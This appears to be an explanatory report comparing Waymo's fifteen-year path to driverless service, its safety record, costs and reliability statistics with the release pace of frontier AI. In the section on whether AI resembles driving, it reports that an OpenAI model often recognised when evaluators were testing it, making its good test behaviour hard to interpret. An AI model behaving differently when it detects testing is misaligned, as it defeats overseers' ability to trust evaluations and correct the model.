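# Waymo's fifteen-year development and the release pace of frontier AI

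## What is being compared, and who draws a lesson from it?

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a service of driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Passengers order a ride in an app, and software drives the car using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Google began the work as a research project in 2009 and made it a separate company in 2016. In late September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and sold more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

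A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. The most familiar are large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text until they can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. The release cadence is the time between one release and the next, for one developer or for the whole field, and is currently weeks or months.

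While a self-driving car is still in testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel and can take over from the software. Driverless operation begins when that person gets out, and Waymo logs the distance from then on as "rider-only" miles. Those miles measure the system's exposure, or how much real use it has had. For a language model, the unit would be users or conversations. A staged release opens a system to more users or uses in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. Waymo did this recently in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it took its first riders earlier in 2026 and then opened the service on October 14 to anyone who downloaded the app (Waymo, 2026).

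"Fifteen years" runs from 2009 to 2024, when Waymo opened San Francisco and Los Angeles to all riders. The figure is round, and its end date is debatable. Phoenix opened earlier, so counting only to the first city gives a smaller number, while the project itself is now in its eighteenth year and still adding territory. The figure covers everything from first research to public service in several large cities, and for much of that time Waymo had no finished product to hold back.

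People argue about those years because of the safety record that followed. According to Waymo's own data, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, with about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death. That is 95% fewer than the 58 expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The main caveat is that this benchmark covers all human drivers on those streets, including drunk and distracted people and people in old cars.

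The age of the cars people drive explains little of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for humans in the newest vehicles. Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to take out of the comparison, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo has not yet driven far enough for anyone to compare deaths alone.

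### Who drew the lesson

In January 2024, Waymo announced that it would soon send cars onto Phoenix freeways with no safety driver. Dave Lee, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, used the occasion to tell companies rushing forward with AI that some caution can be beneficial (Lee, 2024, *Slow-and-Steady Waymo Is Winning the Self-Driving Race*).

In the full text, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, he supports this by comparing Waymo with three rivals. Waymo decided early on to build only a fully self-driving car, because its own tests showed that people who supervise a partly automated car grow complacent and stop watching. Tesla began selling Autopilot, which needs a watchful driver, in 2014. By June 2023 the Washington Post had counted 17 deaths and 736 crashes in which Autopilot was a factor. Uber rushed its programme, according to whistleblowers, and in 2018 one of its test cars killed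 a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was distracted. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, put cars without safety drivers on the streets of San Francisco in December 2020, ahead of Waymo, and boasted to investors of exponential growth. Then a Cruise car dragged a badly injured woman 20 feet. The authorities found that the company had withheld footage of the incident and revoked its testing permit, and its chief executive left. By then Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles and caused three minor injuries.

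Lee concluded that patience protects the people who come into contact with a powerful technology and serves the long-term success of the company that practises it. He had in mind the critics who were then attacking Google for being too slow and cautious in AI compared with Microsoft and OpenAI.

Lee's reporting on the robotaxi business holds up well, but the argument about speed is weaker because the companies differ in many other ways. Tesla sold a different kind of product. Uber's car had a human supervisor who was not paying attention. Cruise lost its permit when officials concluded that it had hidden part of an accident from them, which a slow company could also do. Haste may well have led to all three failures, as Lee believes, but three failures and one success, chosen after the results were known, are not enough to show it.

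The Atlantic returned to the comparison in October 2025. It quoted Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, on Waymo's slow and deliberate progress, and contrasted this with chatbots that their makers had rushed out to the public. But slow progress isn't always deliberate. A company can be slow because its engineers haven't solved the problem, or because it has a working system and chooses to wait for more evidence. Only the second is a choice an AI developer could copy.

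Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece from October 2026, centres on a similar distinction. A month earlier, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for frontier models to gain capability more slowly. The piece replies that research and investment should continue at full speed but release should be slowed, much as drug companies keep developing compounds that can't be sold until they pass trials. Somebody who wants AI to go at "Waymo's pace" could mean slower research or a longer wait before release, and Waymo's fifteen years included some of both.

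Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a related argument in August 2026 in response to rival carmakers who hope that a single large neural network will spare them Waymo's long development. He said that better AI alone would not get a driverless car safely onto the road, and that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate (produce confident falsehoods). As Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out, the value of Waymo's head start depends partly on whether he is right, so he is not a neutral source. His remark reverses the usual comparison by taking the unreliability of frontier models as a reason why cars need more than AI.

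### Iterative deployment

AI developers have their own policy, called iterative deployment, of releasing successive systems early and learning from their use before releasing stronger ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at intellectual work in general) to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, today's systems would be useful mainly as practice, and developers should treat them with far more caution than their actual power calls for. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to study the current one in real use, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."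 Release also gives society time to adapt. *Our approach to AI safety*, an earlier OpenAI post, relies on this point and adds that people who have used the tools are better informed when they take part in decisions about them.

Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are alike in the respects that matter. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that some future model may be too risky for general release. In that case, it might restrict the model to trusted users or a constrained setting, or publish things the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

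This definition is broad enough to fit both fast and slow developers. It requires learning between releases but doesn't specify how long the learning should take, how much evidence is enough, or who has to produce it. A company that releases a new model every six weeks can say that it learns from each one, as can Waymo, which starts service in one city after another and then checks its crash record against its predictions.

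Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, disagreed with the company about its caution over GPT-2 in 2019. He had worked on the release and held that this caution was already iterative deployment, whereas OpenAI now attributed it to an outdated view. His larger objection concerned the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he read OpenAI's new post as inclining the company to release a model unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

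Waymo places that burden on itself. It tests each new version of its software against acceptance criteria before letting it drive without a human. It also maintains a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo writes the criteria, so the arrangement is less strict than it sounds, but the default is not to deploy until the evidence is there.

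Waymo, which others hold up as the model of patience, argues against waiting for perfection. When people ask why it does not hold off, it cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which putting cars that drive slightly better than humans on the road early prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

### Three claims in one

Anyone who says AI developers should learn from Waymo is making at least three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

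One assumption is that slowness produced the safety. Waymo had other advantages that may have contributed, including a rich and patient parent company, an early decision against partial automation, and an expensive set of sensors, which Thirumalai lists first in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles when Lee praised it and 38 times as many by June 2026, so about 97% of the record that people now cite comes from years of rapid growth. If slowness helped, it was the slowness before that expansion. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes how the cars keep meeting situations they were not prepared for, though the injury figures have remained good so far.

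The comparison also depends on AI resembling driving in the ways that matter, but risk is harder to measure for AI. Driving has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and a long statistical record of how often humans crash. American law requires operators to report even minor collisions. Even so, the IIHS researchers could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteers its mileage. Language models have no obvious equivalent of the mile, and people use them for thousands of different things, which can go wrong in different ways. RAND's argument for early release is also hard to apply to AI, because it compares driverless cars with a known toll from human drivers.

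Unlike a robotaxi, a frontier AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not show how it will behave later. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that its evaluators were testing it, which makes its good conduct in those tests hard to interpret.

Some people instead compare how hard it is to make each technology reliable. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's AI work, describes a "march of nines," in which each additional nine of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. If he is right, AI could progress as slowly as self-driving has, even if nobody chooses to slow it down.

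The remaining claim is that a company could move as slowly as Waymo did without losing to its rivals. Waymo let Cruise get ahead of it in San Francisco and still won. A frontier developer's lead in capability over its nearest rival may be much shorter than the delay that caution would require. In Rodriguez's account, a rival can use any week that a company holds back to release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers, so nobody wants to slow down first even if all agree that slowing down would be safer. The same worry arises between countries. After Amodei's appeal in September 2026, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed with, China voiced concern, according to Observer, that the Americans were coordinating to stop it from catching up.

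## What did Waymo do between 2009 and 2026, and what did it cost?

Waymo carried hardly any passengers for most of its history. Google's engineers started work in January 2009, but the public couldn't order a driverless car through an app until October 2020, eleven years and nine months later. Even then, the service covered only part of one metropolitan area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and 27 months later it was taking public riders in fifteen cities.

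Most of the dates below are those on which Google or Waymo announced each step.

| Date | Time since the previous stage | Who could ride, and where | Safety driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | – | Google's own engineers, in California | Yes |
| December 2016 | 7 years 11 months | The project becomes Waymo; still no public riders | Yes, in nearly all tests |
| April 2017 | 4 months | Chosen residents of Phoenix suburbs, free of charge | Yes |
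| November 2017 | 7 months | Waymo staff, in test cars in Chandler, near Phoenix | No, in some cars |
| December 2018 | 13 months | A few hundred paying customers near Phoenix | Yes |
| October 2020 | 22 months | Anyone with the app, in part of the Phoenix area | No |
| June 2024 | 3 years 8 months | Anyone in San Francisco | No |
| November 2024 | 5 months | Anyone in Los Angeles | No |
| February 2026 | 15 months | Public riders in ten markets, by invitation in the newest | No |
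| September 2026 | 7 months | Public riders in fifteen cities, by invitation in the newest | No |

### Eleven years to the first city

Google's founders asked the first team for a car that could drive every mile of ten 100-mile routes on California roads by itself, and the team finished the last route in 2010. The engineers knew the routes beforehand, which made the task much easier than running a taxi service.

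In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small prototype without a steering wheel, so nobody aboard could take over. If a demonstration on a public road counts as success, the project had succeeded less than seven years after it began in 2009. Waymo needed five more years to offer driverless rides to the general public.

Waymo opened its cars to passengers from outside the company in April 2017, when it invited residents of Phoenix's suburbs to apply for free rides. It chose the riders, asked them not to discuss what they saw, and kept a safety driver in the car. That autumn, it removed the safety driver from some test cars in Chandler and put an employee in the back seat instead.

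Waymo launched its paid service, Waymo One, in December 2018 with trained safety drivers at the wheel. The first customers came from its pilot and could now talk about their rides and bring guests. A 2018 date for Waymo's commercial launch therefore refers only to the start of paid rides. Waymo took another 22 months to open a driverless service to the general public, and it then covered only about 50 square miles.

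Waymo mostly changed one thing at a time in these years. It carried passengers from outside the company with a safety driver at the wheel, and tested cars with an empty driver's seat using its own employees as passengers. When it began charging for rides, it again had a safety driver in the car.

### From one city to fifteen

Waymo followed much of the same sequence in San Francisco. Selected residents rode with a safety driver from August 2021 and without one from late 2022. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, and Waymo ended its waiting list in June 2024. Residents without an invitation therefore waited almost three years after the first public rides to get access.

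Waymo moved much faster in some later cities. San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio all opened to everyone on October 14, 2026. San Diego and Tampa had taken their first riders about six weeks earlier, on September 1, but San Antonio had started in February.

Waymo gradually admitted riders in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas became the fifteenth city two weeks later. More than 100,000 people had registered their interest there while Waymo spent months mapping the roads (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Nevada's transport authority had approved the paid service in August, subject to operating conditions (Asianet Newsable, *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*).

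The number of cities Waymo serves is an incomplete measure of its growth, because it usually starts with part of a city and then keeps expanding. In late October it began a one-week expansion of nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about five times the area Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020.

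The conditions for riding also vary. In Austin and Atlanta, people can get a Waymo only through Uber's app, which sends a human driver if no Waymo is near. Waymo will leave that arrangement in January 2028, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company took on partners early on because it lacked the scale to do without them. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 could ride alone in Phoenix from the summer of 2025, and in eight areas by December 2026, if a parent linked their accounts, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).

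Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, starting in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area and later adding Miami and Austin. It halted freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled 3,900 cars to address the software fault responsible, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July.

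The fault, or a similar one, recurred. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in every market. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and no passengers, which is how the whole project operated before 2017.

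### How many rides, and how many miles?

In May 2024 Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week. By March 2026 it had reached 500,000, a tenfold rise in 22 months, or a doubling about every 6.6 months. At that pace it would reach a million a week in October 2026, ahead of its target of doing so by the end of the year.

Waymo has announced no such figure. In October it was still claiming more than 500,000, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year*, and InsideEVs gave the same number in November. In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gave no new count and said Waymo had reported the 500,000 figure "earlier this year".

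Waymo publishes its ride figures as round minimums and seldom updates them, so an unchanged figure does not necessarily mean flat demand. When it announced its February 2026 funding round in *Accelerating our global growth*, Waymo claimed more than 20 million lifetime rides and more than 400,000 a week. In October it still claimed more than 20 million in total, although at 400,000 a week it would have sold about 15 million more since February.

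The evidence from California is firmer because Waymo has to report its trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) covers the third-quarter filings. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, making it the company's busiest month there so far. July and August were much weaker, at about 288,000 a week, and the total for the quarter was 3% lower than in the previous one. The dip coincides with the pause on freeways, but the filings do not establish that the pause caused it.

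California's rides in September were 50% above those of September 2025, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above the peak in April. At 50% growth a year, rides take about 20 months to double. Newer cities may well be growing faster than California, where Waymo already had two large markets. But if California stays near its September level, all the other cities together would have to supply about 640,000 rides a week by the end of December to meet the target. In the spring they were supplying perhaps 170,000, an estimate that subtracts California's April peak from the national figure for March.

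The size of the fleet supports the same conclusion. About 4,000 cars providing 500,000 rides a week average 125 rides each, or about 18 a day. Waymo expected to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which relays reporting by Semafor. At that rate, 8,000 cars would provide the million rides a week. But the same article, published in November, still put the fleet at about 4,000.

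An earlier plan gives some reason to treat the larger fleet plan with caution too. In March 2018 Waymo announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it said could serve a million trips a day. More than eight years later, its entire fleet is a fifth of that size, and it is aiming for a million trips a week.

Mileage has risen more steadily. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The total in the February announcement was 127 million. At that pace, the total would have passed 320 million by the end of September and would be near 370 million at the end of the year.

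All 271.3 million miles come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's published safety comparison for this distance therefore describes its older markets and does not directly measure safety in the ten markets where it started in 2026.

Waymo's term "rider-only" is also slightly misleading, since a car can log such miles with no rider. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million rider-only miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, while rides fell. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of those miles had nobody aboard, up from 41.1%. He suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been moving into position for new territory, or that Waymo may have distributed them less efficiently while the freeways were only partly open. Empty miles still count as driving experience, because an empty car can hit a pedestrian, but they are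 weaker evidence about carrying passengers and bring in no fares.

Waymo also needs remote staff to advise cars that get stuck. They dealt with 161,824 such stops in California that quarter, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the work grows with the distance driven, including miles driven without passengers.

### London and Tokyo

In February, Waymo said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. It was unclear from this wording whether Waymo would carry passengers in those cities by the end of the year. Waymo had six American markets at the time and opened nine more by September. Neither London nor Tokyo had opened by early December.

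Waymo had planned to start a passenger pilot in London in April 2026 and a commercial service in September. First, the Vehicle Certification Agency has to list the car as safe to drive itself in London, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has to issue a passenger permit, and Transport for London has to consent. Popa reported that none of these steps was complete by late August, and that Transport for London's director of strategy had said in July that she saw no rush to publish the guidelines. In October, CNA reported that Waymo was still aiming for 2026. By November, LBC reported that a public service was planned for 2027, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* also put the British debut no earlier than that year. Waymo's cars in London still have safety drivers.

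Waymo began collecting data in Tokyo in 2025 with human-driven cars, its first work on public roads outside the United States. It plans to open a taxi service there in 2027 with two Japanese partners, starting with a small fleet and growing to about 100 cars if regulators approve, according to Reuters' *Waymo, Japanese partners target driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027*. Mawakana promised that the public service would be "unmanned" from its first day. If so, Tokyo will skip the stage in Phoenix and San Francisco when selected members of the public rode with a safety driver for months or years.

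Waymo has named Madrid and Munich for 2027 as well, and Toronto and Singapore for 2028.

### What has it cost?

Nobody outside Alphabet can say exactly what Waymo has cost. The earliest figure comes from Waymo's 2017 trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber, where testimony put Google's spending on the project from 2009 to the end of 2015 at $1.1 billion, or less than $160 million a year. Alphabet funded Waymo for the next four years without publishing the cost separately, and funding rounds give a partial view from 2020 on.

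| When | Amount | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | $1.1 billion | Google, as spending |
| 2016–2019 | Not published | Alphabet |
| 2020 | About $3 billion | Alphabet and its first outside partners |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | Alphabet and outside investors |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Alphabet and outside investors |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | Reportedly $13 billion from Alphabet |
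| October 2026 | $5 billion | Lenders |

The four rounds of investment total about $27 billion, or about $32 billion with the loan. These totals are money raised, not money spent, and Waymo may still hold much of what it raised in 2026. The known sums for the fifteen years up to 2024, which are the $1.1 billion and the rounds of 2020 and 2021, add up to $6.6 billion. The true cost must be higher, since that total includes nothing for 2016 to 2019.

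Waymo raised about four-fifths of the $27 billion in October 2024 or later, when its driverless service was already open to everyone in Phoenix and San Francisco. Investors were paying to expand a working service. The earlier years of research seem to have cost much less, even allowing for the gap in the record.

The February round valued Waymo at $126 billion. In its announcement, Waymo called Alphabet its majority investor and named sixteen other backers, including two Alphabet investment funds, CapitalG and GV. If Alphabet contributed $13 billion, as reported, it supplied about 80% of a round that Waymo presented as led by three outside firms.

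The October loan was Waymo's first borrowing. Waymo initially sought a little over $3 billion, and a group led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street lent it $5 billion. Bloomberg's sources put the interest rate at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). On $5 billion, that margin alone comes to more than $260 million a year, well above what Google spent annually on the entire project in its first seven years.

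### Why Alphabet's accounts do not settle it

Alphabet reports Waymo's results within Other Bets, a division that also includes several smaller businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). These figures cover the whole division, although people often read them as Waymo's own. Alphabet says the revenue comes mainly from autonomous transport and internet services, and it does not publish the split.

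A rough calculation shows that the revenue, at least, can't all be Waymo's. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would give 6.5 million rides a quarter. If fares made up the whole $372 million, the average ride would have cost $57. Rides in California averaged 4.25 miles that quarter, and few people would pay $57 for so short a trip. Other Bets' revenue also rose only 8% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California, its largest market, rose 53%.

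The $2.05 billion loss is harder to divide. Waymo is expanding quickly and probably accounts for much of it, but its exact share is uncertain. If Waymo were responsible for all of it, it would be losing about $315 per ride. That figure would still be a poor measure of what a ride costs, because Waymo is also paying to map and prepare cities where it has no customers yet.

An operating loss also differs from the cash a company spends. It leaves out part of what the company pays for cars and depots in a given quarter, because accountants spread those purchases over several years, and it includes pay in shares. Still, a loss of $2 billion a quarter would use up $16 billion in two years, which may help explain why Waymo went to lenders eight months after the largest funding round in its history.

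### What a rich parent made possible

Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, most of it for technical infrastructure for AI, such as servers and data centres. All the investment Waymo raised from 2020 to February 2026 comes to slightly more than half that amount.

Google's early spending was small beside its revenue too. Alphabet's revenue in 2015 was about $75 billion, and the project's cost of under $160 million a year was roughly 0.2% of that. A start-up with the same engineers would have needed to raise that money from investors every year while earning no fares. Venture capital funds typically promise to return their investors' money in about ten years. A fund that backed the project in 2009 would have reached the end of its term before the public could order a driverless ride.

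Waymo could also miss its deadlines without losing its funding. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. They couldn't, but the project continued. When Waymo launched its paid service in 2018, the cars still needed safety drivers. Alphabet kept funding the research and paying the drivers until Waymo judged that it could do without them. Other Bets lost more than $4 billion every year from 2019 to 2024, according to Alphabet's annual reports, but Google's search advertising brought in more than enough to cover the losses.

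Alphabet's wealth removed one common reason for putting a product on the road too early, which is that the money is about to run out. Waymo's managers were free to wait, but they still had to decide to. Money alone doesn't explain the safety record, since General Motors was also rich and gave up on Cruise.

Waiting was also cheaper for Waymo than it would be for a frontier AI developer. While Waymo held back, its owner paid salaries and kept a fairly small number of test cars. A developer that holds back a model may have billions of dollars' worth of servers that it bought in the expectation of revenue, though those servers can keep running older models for paying customers in the meantime. Alphabet's equipment is hardly idle, since Google's cloud business more than doubled its revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

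Waymo has less of this freedom than it used to. In February it told investors that their money would let it move with "unprecedented velocity" while keeping its safety standards, and it has since made plans that outsiders can check, for the number of cars, rides and cities. On October 29, its worst day since it went public in 2004, Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value. Analysts blamed the search business, not Waymo, but Hong points out that Waymo has to expand inside a company whose investors have just punished it for how much it spends. Waymo's lenders, unlike Google in 2009, will also expect their interest on time, whether or not California lets the cars back onto the freeways.

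## Why did it take so long?

Alphabet could afford to let Waymo wait, but the wait itself had several causes. The technology of 2009 wasn't good enough. Even after the cars could drive well on an ordinary day, engineers had to find and fix failures that appeared only once in thousands or millions of miles. Waymo also needed evidence that a car was safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Regulators added some delay, especially in California. These causes are hard to separate because a single mile of test driving can train the software, expose a fault and count as evidence of safety.

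### Starting before deep learning

Google began the project about three years before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge numbers of examples, transformed image recognition. Its early software used separate specialised models to detect pedestrians, track cars, and work out when a light had turned green. In its August 2026 post on the lessons of its first 200 million driverless miles, Waymo calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. The arrangement also required people to decide in advance what the software should treat as relevant.

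Waymo gradually replaced these parts with a few large models that learn from data what matters. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the newer system. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. A slower one, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast component may find room to pass, but the slower one can signal that the car should turn round. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones.

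In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time went on developing reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, which today's general models provide with almost no extra work. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because those models still have many gaps. His own experience also suggests that the technology was only part of the problem. In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's project took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. Steve Mahan's ride alone through Austin followed in 2015.

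The older technology could already manage a good ride, so its immaturity can explain most of the time before Mahan's ride but less of the five years between that ride and the public opening in Phoenix. Better models may still have helped with the remaining unusual situations. Waymo grew fastest in the years of large models, which fits that idea, but by then it also had far more money and cars.

Waymo denies that better AI offers a shortcut. Rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems, in which one neural network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo mainly objects that engineers can't easily work out why such a network made a decision, so the company keeps a separate system in the car that checks each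 planned path against physical limits and traffic law. It also argues that improving a driver-assistance system isn't enough to make it driverless, because the person at the wheel handles situations that the software would otherwise have to handle.

These are reasonable engineering arguments, but Waymo has an interest in making them, because its head start is worth more if others accept them. Its own history weakens one of them. Waymo now insists that nothing can replace driverless miles, yet by its own count it drove only about 74,000 in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened there to the public. A newcomer could start equally small. If one of the end-to-end companies matched Waymo's safety record after far fewer years of work, that would suggest the technology of 2009 was the main cause of the delay, although the newcomer would also have benefited from everything Waymo has published.

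### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long gap between his perfect ride and a usable product with the march of nines, his rule that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth, but a passenger soon stops noticing the improvement. Someone who takes ten rides a week would experience a failure every week at 90%, about every two years at 99.9%, and less than once in a lifetime at 99.999%. At 99.999%, a company selling 500,000 rides a week would still have five failures a week.

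A self-driving car needs many nines of reliability because human drivers crash so rarely. According to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), there were 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. A human driver therefore gets through a mile without a reported injury about 99.9999% of the time (six nines) and without a death about 99.999999% of the time (eight nines).

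Karpathy says his team at Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. If each nine takes 20 to 30 months, going from one to eight would take 12 to 17 years. Waymo's fifteen years fall within that range, but the match means little because Karpathy didn't say what unit he was counting, such as miles or rides, or what qualified as a failure. He also said he didn't know the exact number. The choice of unit alone can change the number of nines. A car that completes 99.9% of miles without a mistake completes only 99% of ten-mile rides without one.

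There is also reason to expect the work to grow with each nine, because engineers usually have to see a fault several times to fix it. Seeing a fault ten times takes about 10,000 miles of driving if it occurs once in 1,000 miles, and about 10 million if it occurs once in a million. With the same few test cars, each nine would take ten times as long as the one before. The work can stay constant only if the means of finding failures improve about as fast as the failures become rarer.

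Waymo has put much of its effort into improving these methods. When it applied to run cars without test drivers, after nearly a decade of work, it reported 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. In its simulator, the surrounding traffic now reacts to what Waymo's car does. In a replayed recording, the other cars carry on as before even when Waymo's car brakes or swerves, so engineers can't learn how the encounter would have ended. A separate program, the Critic, searches the driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better responses, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation.

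Waymo's crash record is a partial test of Karpathy's rule. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles than with human driving. At 271.3 million miles the reduction was 82%, so by this measure Waymo hardly improved. Another nine would have meant a reduction of about 98%.

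These figures are a poor measure of engineering progress because they are averages over all miles to date, the method of comparison changed between them, and Waymo was entering new territory throughout. They also count every injury crash, whoever was at fault. In Waymo's latest data, its cars had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Even a careful driver can't always avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one freeway crash in which an SUV driver tried to get around a Waymo, hit a pickup truck in the next lane and sent it over a railing.

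The march of nines is a practitioners' rule of thumb, and nobody has measured how much work each nine takes. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the last failures take far longer to remove than people expect after seeing a good demonstration. Waymo still had to take its cars off freeways in 2026 because of construction zones, about seventeen years after the project began.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the usual emphasis on strange situations. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should check routine driving as well as rare cases. The advice is sensible, but the percentage doesn't show that strange situations are harmless. Cars spend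 nearly all their time in ordinary conditions, so most crashes could happen there even if the risk per mile were much higher elsewhere. Rare failures can also occur in ordinary conditions, as when software misjudges one routine left turn in a million.

### How many miles would prove it?

Even if engineers had removed enough failures, they would still have to show that they had. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take if miles driven were the only evidence.

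Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is then 1 − p, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than p, n has to be large enough that a fleet exactly as bad as p would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and when p is tiny the denominator is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles.

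The rule also shows that a demonstration proves little. If Karpathy's perfect ride was ten miles long, it established with 95% confidence only that the car failed less often than about once every three miles.

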